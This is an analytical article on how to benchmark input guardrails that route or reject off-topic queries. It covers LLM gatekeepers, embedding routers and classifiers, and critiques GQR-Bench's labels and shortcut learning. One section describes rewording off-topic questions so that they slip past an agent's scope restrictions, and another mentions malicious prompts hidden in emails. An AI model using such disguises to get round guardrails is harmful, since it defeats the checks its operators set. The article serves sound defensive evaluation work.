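# How to benchmark input guardrails fairly: LLM gatekeepers, embedding routers and fine-tuned classifiers on out-of-domain queries

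## What an input guardrail decides, and the three ways to build one

An input guardrail is a component that reads a user's query before the main system does and decides whether to let it through. The main system is usually a chatbot or an agent built on a large language model (LLM), which by default will attempt almost any request, so a bank's assistant may well write a sonnet if a customer asks for one. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a customer-support agent with an input check that blocks requests for help with maths homework. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* calls this kind of check a "topical guardrail". A safety filter instead looks for harmful content or attempts to trick the model, though developers often want one component to do both jobs.

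An assistant might answer questions about law, finance and health, with a specialist model for each subject. A tenant asks whether her landlord may keep the deposit even though she left the flat clean. This in-domain (ID) query should go to the legal model. Someone else asks which countries border Bolivia, which is plainly out of domain (OOD), or far-OOD. A dog owner asks what symptoms to watch for after the dog has eaten grapes. If the health model covers only human patients, this query is near-OOD, because its medical wording closely resembles that of a supported query but the guardrail should still reject it. A fourth user sends a string of insults, which no domain covers either.

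A guardrail can send an ID query to the correct domain, send it to the wrong one (misrouting), or block it (false rejection). It can either block an OOD query (correct rejection) or let it through (false acceptance). *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber, 2026) lists four outcomes in all because its guardrail only approves or blocks queries; misrouting becomes possible when the guardrail also has to pick a destination. Some errors do more harm than others. Falsely accepting the Bolivia question wastes a little computation, while falsely accepting the grape question may give a dog owner advice meant for humans. If the guardrail blocks the tenant's question, she doesn't get an answer she was entitled to.

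*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. Given k domains, D₁ to Dₖ, the guardrail must assign each new query a label from 1 to k or conclude that it belongs to none of the domains. The task is hard because the guardrail needs k + 1 possible outputs, but training data exist only for the k domains. Nobody can collect a fair sample of everything else that people might type.

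The problem is older than chatbots. Ordinary text classification makes a closed-world assumption that every class in the test data also occurred in training. In *DOC*, Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) dropped this assumption and called for a classifier that covers the known classes plus one more, "rejection". A developer could instead split the work between one component that chooses the domain and another that decides whether to route the query at all. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) argue against this split because every request then incurs the overhead of two components, and the two can disagree.

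### An LLM gatekeeper

The simplest guardrail to set up is another language model with a prompt. In the version that Šléher and colleagues tested, the fixed part of the prompt describes the model as a text classifier and lists four permitted categories (Law, Finance, Health and Other). It instructs the model to use Other for anything that does not clearly belong to the first three, and to reply with only the category name. The variable part contains the user's query and ends with "Category:", which the model completes. For the deposit question, a working gatekeeper produces "Law", and the surrounding program matches this to one of the four categories and sends the query to the legal model. For the Bolivia question, the gatekeeper produces "Other" and the program returns a refusal.

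Nobody has trained this guardrail on legal or medical queries. It separates law from the rest using the label words and the model's earlier general training, so the owner can add a domain by typing its name. But the label "Health" doesn't specify whether animals count, so the grape question may or may not be classified under it. Developers respond by writing a longer description of the scope. For example, the configuration in OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* names a model, describes the scope in a sentence or two (an online shop's support desk, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions) and sets a minimum confidence of 0.7 for the check to trip.

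Pal and colleagues found that an LLM guardrail caught far more out-of-domain messages when it was given a list of the agent's permitted intents. They tested one guardrail on 2,180 labelled messages written for four kinds of agent, in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office tasks. With only a generic description of the agent, it caught 57.3% of out-of-domain messages. A list of permitted intents raised this to 83.3%, and a revised list to 93.5%, while the share of legitimate messages blocked stayed near 3.7%. The revision drew on errors from the previous round, so the last gain is probably somewhat overstated, although Pal and colleagues also report a held-out check. The gain from 57.3% to 83.3% does not have this problem.

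Many small models seem to fail at the last step, when a program reads off the label. In the 2026 follow-up, Šléher and colleagues ran 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, Granite 4 Tiny, rejected 99.75% of OOD queries but sent only 37.29% of ID queries to the right domain, which makes it close to useless as a guardrail. The researchers then rebuilt the prompt with DSPy, a library that generates prompts from a declared set of inputs and permitted outputs. ID accuracy rose to 90.90% with no change to the model's weights, while the OOD rejection rate fell to 76.45%. The gain in ID accuracy supports their view that the model could tell the subjects apart but had failed to give a permitted label. They also concede that the scores alone cannot distinguish missing knowledge from bad formatting or a refusal on principle.

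### An embedding router

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. An embedding router uses these lists, or vectors, as its only evidence. The best-known library for the purpose is probably Semantic Router, and Aurelio AI's *Overview* sets out the procedure. The developer writes a few example queries ("utterances") for each domain, and the router computes their vectors once, in advance. When a query q arrives, the router computes its vector too and compares it with each utterance u, usually by cosine similarity:

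cos(q, u) = (q · u) / (‖q‖ ‖u‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The deposit question is (0.6, 0.8), and the law domain contains the utterance "Can my landlord raise the rent mid-lease?" at (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A finance utterance about a mortgage deposit, at (1, 0), scores 0.60, and a health utterance at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, law and finance both qualify, and the query goes to law because its score is higher. If no utterance reaches the cut-off, the router returns no domain, as it should for the Bolivia question. The grape question is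 harder to reject because the router measures resemblance, and a question about a poisoned dog resembles one about a poisoned child.

Scores for different routes can be close. In an example from Aurelio AI's documentation, a greeting with the word "politics" tacked on scores 0.859 for politics and 0.835 for small talk. The scale also varies between embedding models, so a cut-off that suits one may work badly for another. Aurelio AI's *Threshold optimization* demonstrates this on four routes with about five utterances each. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the router handled 23 of 66 test queries correctly. After an automatic search for better cut-offs, which lowered the one for politics to 0.05, it handled 59. The search used the same 66 queries as the final count, and only seven of them were off-topic, so the second result is weak evidence of how the router would handle new off-topic queries.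 The results do show that the default was badly wrong for that embedding model.

### A trained classifier

The remaining approach learns the domains from labelled queries, thousands of them where the embedding router has a handful. The example that matters most below is WideMLP, a small neural network whose input is a bag of words: which words the query contains, with rare words weighted more heavily than common ones, and with word order thrown away. Šléher and colleagues gave it one hidden layer of 1,024 units and one output per domain. Each output passes through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1:

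s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The three outputs separately score whether a query belongs to law, finance or health, so they need not sum to 1. The deposit question might score 0.997 for law, 0.31 for finance and 0.01 for health. Under the rule from Shu and colleagues, the guardrail rejects a query if every output is below its threshold and otherwise chooses the domain with the highest output. At a threshold of 0.99, the deposit question goes to law, while the Bolivia question, with outputs of perhaps 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, is rejected. Suppose the grape question scores 0.96 for health. It would be rejected at a threshold of 0.99 but accepted at 0.90, so this kind of guardrail's decision may depend on a threshold that was chosen without considering questions about dogs.

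Other trained classifiers use the same logic with different features. fastText, a text classification library, uses word vectors and fragments of words. One yes-or-no fastText classifier was trained per domain, and a query is rejected if all three classifiers return no. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes, can take sentence embeddings as input. Embedding routers also use sentence embeddings, but an SVM learns its boundary from labelled data. Finally, one can fine-tune an encoder such as BERT, a pre-trained language model that represents text but does not generate it, by continuing its training on the labelled queries.

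### Why a softmax cannot reject by itself

Most classifiers with more than two classes end in a softmax and not in separate sigmoids. A softmax turns the raw scores z₁ to zₖ into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₖ)

and the denominator forces them to sum to 1. If the only classes are law, finance and health, the whole of the probability goes to law, finance and health, and the largest share can never fall below a third. There is no output for "none of these".

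Suppose the Bolivia question gets raw scores of −4, −6 and −7, which are strong evidence against all three domains. The sigmoids are 0.018, 0.002 and 0.001, so the query fails any sensible threshold. The softmax gives 84%, 11% and 4%. It would give the same percentages for raw scores of 6, 4 and 3, where the evidence favours all three domains, because adding a constant to every score cancels out of the formula. Softmax therefore keeps the differences between the scores but loses their overall level, which the guardrail needs to reject the query. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, accordingly argue that the probabilities of the known classes should not have to sum to 1 when unknown classes will appear.

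Adding a rule that rejects any query whose top probability is below, say, 90% would stop the Bolivia question, which scored 84%. But it would also reject a question about dividing a pension in a divorce. That question fits law and finance equally well, so its top probability is only about 50%, even though two of the three specialists could answer it. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) notes that such a threshold "rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes."

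Shu and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment. They trained classifiers on 5 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested them on all 20. They scored the results by macro-F1, which averages over classes and penalizes both missed items and wrongly assigned ones. OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method for adding an "unknown" class to a softmax network, scored 35.7. Separate sigmoids with a threshold of 0.5 scored 75.9, and fitting a stricter threshold to each class raised this to 82.3. The stricter thresholds lost their advantage when the classifiers had trained on 15 of the 20 topics, as one might expect with fewer unfamiliar topics. They scored 86.2, against 87.4 for the 0.5 threshold. Šléher and colleagues adopted the sigmoids but use one threshold for all domains, citing later work in which a well-chosen common threshold did as well.

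Sigmoid outputs make rejection possible but don't guarantee it. The "law" output is trained with legal queries as positive examples and financial and medical queries as negative ones. None of these examples concern the borders of Bolivia, so its output for such a query won't necessarily be low. In the results below, one classifier with sigmoid outputs and a threshold of 0.99 admits four in five OOD queries.

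Developers also mix the approaches. Uber tried a hybrid in which embeddings handle the easy cases and an LLM handles the rest. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production router whose owners use AND, OR and NOT to combine keyword rules, embedding similarity and trained domain classifiers. Published comparisons, however, are mostly between unmixed approaches.

### GQR-Bench

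The Guarded Query Routing Benchmark (GQR-Bench) is such a comparison. Šléher and colleagues assembled it from ten public datasets. Three supply the domains, with legal questions from the Stack Exchange forums, finance questions, and health questions from an online medical service. Each contributes 15,000 queries, split at random or nearly so, for a total of 28,800 training, 7,200 validation and 9,000 test queries. The other seven datasets appear only in the test, so a guardrail's builder has no OOD queries to train on, consistent with the formal definition.

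| OOD test set | Kind of text | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | hate speech | 5,935 |
| Jigsaw | toxic comments | 3,214 |
| Web Questions | general factual questions | 2,032 |
| TUKE SK | hate speech in Slovak | 959 |
| OLID | offensive language | 860 |
| dk_hate | offensive language in Danish | 329 |
| Machine Learning | questions about machine learning | 128 |

These add up to 13,457 queries, and 84% of them come from the five collections of abusive or hateful text. This choice greatly affects what the benchmark can measure.

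The GQR-Bench software package scores a function that takes the text of a query and returns one label, so it can test any type of guardrail. ID accuracy is the share of ID queries that reach the correct domain, and misrouted and rejected queries both count as errors. The OOD rejection rate, called OOD accuracy in the benchmark, is the unweighted average of the rates on the seven test sets, so the 128 questions about machine learning count as much as the 5,935 posts from HateXplain. The GQR-Score is the harmonic mean of ID accuracy and the OOD rejection rate, so it is low if either one is low.

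| Guardrail | Approach | ID accuracy | OOD rejection rate | GQR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM gatekeeper | 95.66 | 88.00 | 91.67 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | trained on bags of words | 84.49 | 91.25 | 87.74 |
| bge-small + SVM | trained on frozen embeddings | 99.42 | 71.15 | 82.94 |
| fastText | trained on word vectors | 95.80 | 68.85 | 80.12 |
| MiniLM + Semantic Router | embedding router | 90.00 | 42.45 | 57.69 |
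| Multilingual BERT, threshold 0.99 | fine-tuned encoder | 99.90 | 19.80 | 33.05 |

Law, finance and health queries are easy to tell apart. Five of the six guardrails get at least 90% of the ID queries right, and BERT gets nearly all of them. Rejection rates for OOD queries vary much more, from 20% to 91%, and largely determine the ranking. WideMLP is the exception among the classifiers because it rejects more OOD queries than Llama but gets about 1,400 of the 9,000 legitimate queries wrong, compared with about 390 for Llama. The embedding router performs poorly, but it had only a few example utterances per domain, while the classifiers had thousands of labelled queries.

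GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small commercial model of 2024, scored 91.61, practically level with Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 41.72. It rejected 99.82% of OOD queries but routed only 26.37% of ID queries correctly, the same pattern that Granite 4 Tiny later showed. The paper also tests ready-made safety products. Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, rejected over 90% of HateXplain and almost none of the general factual questions, which is not really a fault in a safety filter that had not been given the three domains. The paper's claim that the two Llama Guard models let through just 34.21% and 22.56% of legitimate ID queries is best set aside. Those figures match, to the second decimal, the same models' average rejection rates over the seven OOD sets, so one of the two tables very likely contains a copying error.

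### The case for small classifiers

Šléher and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from these results, which in its strongest form is that anyone who wants to use an LLM as a guardrail should have to justify it. A guardrail handles every query, including the ones it refuses, so its cost and latency apply to all traffic. Routing is text classification, where simple models have often performed about as well as far larger ones. A threshold on sigmoid outputs largely fixes their supposed inability to reject kinds of queries they were never trained on, and WideMLP had the highest rejection rate in the table above. Overall, WideMLP reached 95.71% of the best LLM's score (87.74 against 91.67), and it takes under 4 milliseconds per query, compared with about 62 for Llama. It also needs little or no GPU capacity and no contract with a model provider.

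Some support comes from *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), which describes an off-topic guardrail built at JPMorgan Chase for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. The team lacked OOD training data, so they generated it with two LLMs. One wrote off-topic queries, and the other tried to tell them from real ones and explained its judgments. The team used those explanations to improve the first LLM's prompt. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a language model small enough for modest hardware, on 250 of the generated queries and 250 real harmless ones. On 200 real queries labelled by people, the fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 0.66, against 0.45 for a prompted GPT-5.2.

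The margin is less impressive than it looks, mainly because GPT-5.2 did so poorly, but also because only 46 of the 200 test queries were off-topic. The other 154 were legitimate, so a guardrail that approved everything would have an accuracy of 0.77 and a macro-F1 of about 0.44. GPT-5.2 scored 0.72 and 0.45, so it caught almost none of the off-topic queries. An LLM had written its prompt to keep the experimenters from favouring one side. Uber's detection rate changed considerably with the wording of the scope, so a poor prompt is at least as plausible an explanation as a poor model.

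The figure of 95.71% is also out of date. It compares WideMLP with the best LLM in the 2025 tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the follow-up, Šléher and colleagues ran newer and larger models on the same benchmark, and the best of them, Gemma 3 27B, scored 96.01. WideMLP's 87.74 is about 91% of that. The change looks larger when measured as the shortfall from a perfect score, which is 12.3 points for WideMLP, 8.3 for Llama and 4.0 for Gemma. Šléher and colleagues now recommend mid-sized language models where the accuracy justifies the slower response, but still hold that such models should not replace classical classifiers everywhere.

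Pal and colleagues at Uber chose an LLM instead. They considered embedding retrieval, a fine-tuned classifier, the hybrid and an LLM, and put a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 into production. In their tests on one production agent, it approved 99 to 100% of legitimate queries and let through 5% of generic out-of-domain ones. They compare the four designs only by grade (low, medium, high), not by error rate, so outsiders cannot check how much worse the classifier was. They rejected the classifier because it performed well for agents represented in its training data but worse for new agents and for old ones whose permitted scope had changed. Each change required another round of training, whereas with an LLM they only edit the description. GQR-Bench fixes its three domains before training and never changes them, so its scores do not reflect the work of retraining.

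## What counts as out of domain

Šléher and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for everything a guardrail should keep out, including questions about unrelated subjects, questions in other languages, and unsafe text. Their formal definition covers only the first of these, since it depends only on whether a query belongs to one of the k domains. A legal question still belongs to the law domain if it is written in Slovak or full of slurs. Anyone who labels a test set has to decide how to treat such queries, which is easier after separating four notions that are often merged.

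Suppose an assistant covers law, finance and human health, works only in English, and has a guardrail trained on carefully written English forum posts.

| Query | Supported topic? | Like the training data? | Supported language? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant asks how to get her deposit back | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same question, with racist abuse of the landlord | yes | partly | yes | no |
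| The same question in Slovak | yes | no | no | yes |
| The same question in text-message shorthand | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A polite question about roasting a chicken | no | no | yes | yes |
| The question about the dog and the grapes | no | largely | yes | yes |

Only the last two are out of domain. The owner may also want to reject the Slovak question and the abusive one, but for different reasons, and the users should probably get different replies. For example, "Please write in English" helps the Slovak tenant more than "I can't discuss that topic".

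The column on training data causes the most confusion. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains "out of distribution" with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Foxes and houses are out of distribution for it, but so are dogs of any breed missing from the training photographs. Like the missing breed, the tenant's question in shorthand is out of distribution but in domain, so the guardrail should accept it. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would therefore be a faulty guardrail, because it would block the shorthand question and might well admit the dog question. Below, OOD always means out of domain.

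Šléher and colleagues gave the LLM gatekeepers and NeMo Guardrails different instructions about language and abuse for the same test. Their prompt for the LLM gatekeepers has no rule about either, so a model that follows it should label the Slovak deposit question "Law". For NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to a chatbot, they wrote a longer prompt that also forbids abusive language and requires English. We can't tell from the results how much this difference mattered, because all the Slovak and Danish texts in GQR-Bench come from collections made for research on hateful or offensive language. Topic and language change together, often along with tone, so a rejection could be due to any of them.

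### Near and far

An OOD query is near-OOD or far-OOD depending on how closely it resembles supported queries, and researchers measure this resemblance in different ways. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses distance in a model's feature space. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, near-OOD images show new classes in a familiar style, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in style. For a classifier of ordinary photographs, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

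The remaining measure comes from Winkens and colleagues, and *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) applies it to pairs of image datasets. It estimates how readily trained classifiers would confuse the OOD items with a supported class k:

CLPₖ = log( (1/n) Σ cₖ(x) )

Here n is the number of OOD items, and cₖ(x) is the probability of class k for item x, averaged over several classifiers. The result is called the confusion log probability. When the supported classes are handwritten digits and the OOD items are pictures of clothing, it lies between −7.26 and −7.15, an average probability of under 0.1%. The paper's cut-off between near and far is −6.5, or about 0.15%. A graded measure is useful, but this one depends on the classifiers used to compute it. If they resemble one of the guardrails in a comparison, the "near"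 queries will be the ones that are hardest for that guardrail.

With text, these measures can disagree. An angry tweet about a vet's bill is close to health and finance in topic but unlike a patient's letter to a doctor in style. A forum post about roasting chicken can have the same layout, length and tone as one about tenancy. A topical guardrail is supposed to decide by topic, so it seems best to grade nearness by topic and hold style constant.

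### Out-of-scope queries in intent detection

Designers of task-oriented dialogue systems faced the same problem before LLMs were widely used. These systems support a fixed list of intents, such as transferring money or reporting a lost card. Most public datasets gave every query an intent, so researchers could not use them to test rejection. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019) introduced a dataset now known as CLINC150, with 22,500 queries for 150 intents in ten domains. It includes another 1,200 "out-of-scope" queries, which are requests users might reasonably make but the system does not support.

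Crowd workers wrote the in-scope and out-of-scope queries in the same way, so style does little to tell them apart. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, but "create a contact labeled mom" is not. To keep the out-of-scope queries varied, the researchers wrote prompts for them and used at most four queries from each. Only about 69% of the queries written for those prompts were out of scope, and people who knew all 150 intents had to identify the ones that were in scope. The researchers also put all of a worker's in-scope queries into a single split (training, validation or test), so that a classifier couldn't benefit from training on the writing habits of workers it was evaluated on.

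With a confidence threshold, BERT reached 96.2% accuracy on in-scope queries but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. The best rate for any system was 66.0%, after training on 250 out-of-scope examples. Larson and colleagues contrasted their data with earlier tests that borrowed out-of-scope examples from other datasets. They objected that borrowed examples come from a few coherent classes that differ substantially from the supported ones. The objection also applies to GQR-Bench, which appeared six years later.

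Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, then showed that CLINC150 is also too easy in one respect, because nearly all of its out-of-scope queries are far-OOD for a banking assistant. Of the 100 they read, four related to banking and none to credit cards. So they made harder queries by treating some intents within a domain as unsupported. They kept ten of the 15 banking intents and excluded five that resembled them. For example, the assistant supported asking for a bill's balance but not asking when the bill was due. They did the same for credit cards. In BANKING77, a dataset of 77 banking intents, they excluded 27 at random.

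The figures below are for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on ten examples per intent. It was generally the best of the five models tested.

| Supported domain | Rejected, unrelated queries | Rejected, queries from inside the domain | Accuracy on supported queries (unrelated / inside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 95.6 | 86.4 | 89.2 / 76.6 |
| Credit cards | 94.6 | 83.9 | 87.5 / 81.0 |
| BANKING77 | 94.0 | 79.1 | 70.3 / 59.7 |

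The last column has two values because the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each kind of test. In the near-OOD test, the model caught fewer OOD queries and also got more supported queries wrong. Shared vocabulary is only part of the reason. When Zhang and colleagues hid the five words that the most confusable pairs of intents had in common, most of the confusions remained. One query still contained "what day" and "my water", which point to a due date, but the model assigned it to the supported intent for bill balances with a confidence of 0.84.

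Both datasets remain in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) tests on CLINC150 and BANKING77. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test queries as a "none" class, though two earlier studies in its area had discarded them.

### What the OOD sets in GQR-Bench measure

Only two of the seven OOD sets in GQR-Bench, Web Questions and the 128 machine-learning questions, consist of benign off-topic queries, the kind a topical guardrail mainly has to reject. The rejection rates below, from the results of Šléher and colleagues, are shown separately for these two sets and the five abuse collections.

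| Guardrail | Mean of the five abuse collections | Web Questions | Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.87 | 90.55 | 46.09 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 89.17 | 99.16 | 93.75 |
| fastText | 69.66 | 70.37 | 63.28 |
| bge-small + SVM | 68.30 | 59.69 | 96.88 |
| MiniLM + Semantic Router | 30.25 | 96.70 | 49.22 |
| Multilingual BERT, threshold 0.99 | 26.26 | 7.28 | 0.00 |

The embedding router, which came next to last of the six overall, rejects more of both benign sets than Llama. Its poor overall rate is due to the abuse collections. An owner who already runs a separate safety filter might care only about the two columns on the right, and there WideMLP is clearly ahead of Llama. But the last column is based on 128 questions about a single subject, of which Llama admitted 69. The result also seems specific to the models of the time, since Šléher and colleagues found in their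 2026 follow-up that Gemma 3 27B admitted only one.

The follow-up describes the five abuse collections as containing "unsafe or adversarial content", and the benchmark's project page reports their average as a measure of how well guardrails handle unsafe text. At least two of the collections appear to be mostly harmless, because test sets for offensive language also include inoffensive examples for contrast. GQR-Bench has 860 texts from OLID, the same number as the official test set in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019), where annotators judged 620 tweets not offensive. Its 329 Danish texts match the size of the test set in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), where 288 comments were not offensive. If the benchmark includes both test sets whole, as the sizes suggest, about three quarters of these texts are inoffensive. HateXplain probably contains mostly harmful text, since both of Meta's Llama Guard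 safety filters rejected more than 90% of its posts.

Most of the ordinary remarks are presumably still off-topic, so they can serve as OOD queries, but not as a test of safety. Šléher and colleagues call the performance of these Llama Guard filters "surprisingly weak", partly because the smaller one rejected only 12.77% of the Danish set and the larger one 5.17%. A flawless safety filter would reject only the 41 offensive comments, or 12.5% of that set. On OLID, a flawless filter would reject 27.9%, while the larger Llama Guard rejected 24.77% and the smaller one 61.40%, which counts as the better result in GQR-Bench. But 61.40% is 528 tweets, and only 240 tweets in the set are offensive, so at least 288 of those rejections were false alarms.

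The same issue affects a finding in the follow-up. Šléher and colleagues report that OLID and Web Questions are typically the hardest sets to reject, and infer that offensive language remains difficult for gatekeepers. That may be true, but if most of the OLID tweets are inoffensive, some may just mention hospitals, courts or taxes, and a gatekeeper that labels a tweet about a hospital "Health" may be correct.

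### Labels that come from the source

All of this is possible because GQR-Bench labels each query by its source dataset, not its content. Every item in Web Questions counts as OOD, but a set of general factual questions may well include some like "what did Chopin die of" or "what currency does Peru use" (both invented here). Reasonable people would disagree about whether a health or finance assistant should answer these. ID labels have the same weakness. A post about inheritance tax on a legal forum counts as law, so a guardrail that sends it to finance is marked wrong.

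Questionable labels matter more as scores rise. Gemma 3 27B accepted about 112 of the 2,032 Web Questions, and nobody has published how many of those acceptances were defensible. The three best models in the follow-up are within 0.44 points of one another, so a few dozen wrong labels could change their order. Šléher and colleagues take the narrow gap as a sign that the benchmark saturates once a model is capable enough.

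An audit would give two or three readers a written description of the scope and the text of each query, without its source. They would record every domain the query falls under, if any. They would separately note its language, whether it is abusive, and whether it is a request at all, since many hateful posts contain no request. The readers need to see both the queries that strong guardrails got "wrong" and a random sample of those they got "right", because label errors in the first group lower scores and label errors in the second raise them.

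### Learning the source instead of the subject

Each supported domain in GQR-Bench has a single source, so a trained classifier can also learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but not in general. Suppose that most messages to the online medical service begin by greeting a doctor. A classifier could then do well on "health" by learning the greeting. Its ID accuracy would be excellent because the test messages come from the same service, and the weakness would appear only when a real user typed "rash after amoxicillin?" and got a refusal. BERT's ID accuracy of 99.90% therefore doesn't show whether it learned to recognize the three subjects or just the three websites.

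Unfamiliar style can also produce correct rejections for the wrong reason. One classifier in the 2025 tests combined word counts with XGBoost, a decision-tree method. It rejected all the Danish texts and 99.90% of the Slovak ones, but only 58 to 67% of texts in the English abuse collections. It was probably reacting to unknown words. If so, it would be just as likely to reject the Slovak tenant's question.

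The best measurement of how much shortcuts may add to a classifier's benchmark score comes from research on detecting malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content and instructions hidden in an email that an agent is processing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each user message, then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those activations to tell malicious prompts from benign ones.

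Fomin evaluated this classifier in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, in rotation, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains the classifier on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one, again in rotation. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which means the share of such pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

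In the same comparison on other models, the gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B to 16.5 for Qwen 3.5 2B (the two AUCs printed for that model differ by 16.9). The loss varied widely between datasets, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

A classifier can also identify a prompt's source dataset from the activations. It was right 96.6% of the time when the activations were broken down into sparse features, and 89.1% of the time with the raw activations behind the AUC figures above. This makes shortcuts easy to learn, especially as 11 of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so the source determines the label. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two classes. Duplication doesn't explain it either. About a tenth of the prompts had exact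 copies in another dataset, all of them benign, and Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap.

Shortcuts may not cause the whole gap, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Deleting 14 features identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst removed the activation directions that best identified the source, which suggests that information about source and malice partly overlaps. Some of the gap may also arise because holding out a dataset can remove a type of attack that occurs nowhere else. A classifier that misses a new type of attack hasn't necessarily learned the wrong thing about the types it was trained on.

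Applying any of this to topic boundaries is an inference. It may carry over because each source in GQR-Bench's training data has only one label, as in Fomin's single-class datasets. But the gap might be much smaller, because vocabulary indicates subject more clearly than it indicates malice. "Landlord" and "dividend" are good evidence of law and finance on any website. Nobody can measure the gap on GQR-Bench as it stands, because holding out the only legal dataset would leave no legal training data. The concern applies mainly to trained classifiers. A gatekeeper with only a prompt has not been fitted to the three training sets, so it has had less opportunity to learn their quirks.

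### Off-topic questions in disguise

People can also use style to mislead a model deliberately. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts (standing instructions) to turn language models into 21 agents, each with a narrow purpose, lists of what it should and should not do, and a standard reply for refusals. The basic OOD test gave every agent the same 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions on factual subjects. For the harder test, another language model reworded each question to look like something the agent handles, while keeping the answer the same. A further model judged that the content was preserved in 98.55% of cases. GPT-5 wrote 50 in-domain questions per agent, and the researchers kept only those that all three annotators judged to be in domain.

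| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Direct OOD questions refused | Reworded OOD questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |

Qwen-3's results in the first two columns are nearly perfect. Mistral did far better on the reworded questions but refused more than a quarter of the supported ones. Results also varied by language. In Hindi, Qwen-3 refused 61.57% of the reworded questions, over twice the English rate, and Mistral accepted only 48.95% of the supported ones. A multilingual assistant evidently needs testing in each of its languages, with both supported and unsupported queries.

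These figures describe the model that answers the user, and Lei and colleagues did not test a separate guardrail. A gatekeeper might be fooled less often because it only has to label the request, without also trying to be helpful, but that would need its own experiment. The gap between 99.32% and 28.70% is probably also somewhat larger than the gap between ordinary far-OOD and near-OOD queries. Exam questions with answer options are easy to recognize by their format, and the reworded versions are deliberately disguised, unlike the dog owner's query.

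### A recipe for a test set

A better test for the law, finance and health assistant would start with a written scope, detailed enough to settle whether a question about a dog eating grapes counts as health. Without one, the LLM gatekeeper and the people who check the labels will each apply their own definition of the domain.

Each domain then needs several sources. For law, these might be a public forum, an advice charity's inbox and an existing chatbot's logs. The experimenter trains on two sources and tests on the third, rotating which one is held out. This applies Fomin's procedure to ID queries. Accuracy on the held-out source better indicates how well the guardrail will handle queries from new users. Publishing it alongside accuracy on the familiar sources is useful because a large gap may mean that the guardrail relies on shortcuts, or that the sources really differ, which readers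 can check.

The OOD queries should come from the same kinds of sources as the ID queries, so that a guardrail can't tell them apart by style. Stack Exchange, which supplied GQR-Bench's legal questions, also has forums on cooking and pets, whose posts have the same format. If a source has no off-topic material, the people who write the ID queries can also write the OOD ones, as they did for CLINC150.

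Three grades of nearness to the supported domains would probably be enough. Cooking queries are far from all the domains, and veterinary queries are near one of them. The hardest queries fall inside a supported domain, and one can create them by excluding part of that domain, as Zhang and colleagues did with banking. For instance, the scope might include tenancy and employment law but exclude immigration law. Human readers should assign the grades, since using an embedding model would bias the benchmark for or against routers that use the same model. The rejection rate should be reported separately for each grade, because a guardrail that reliably rejects cooking queries may still accept immigration queries.

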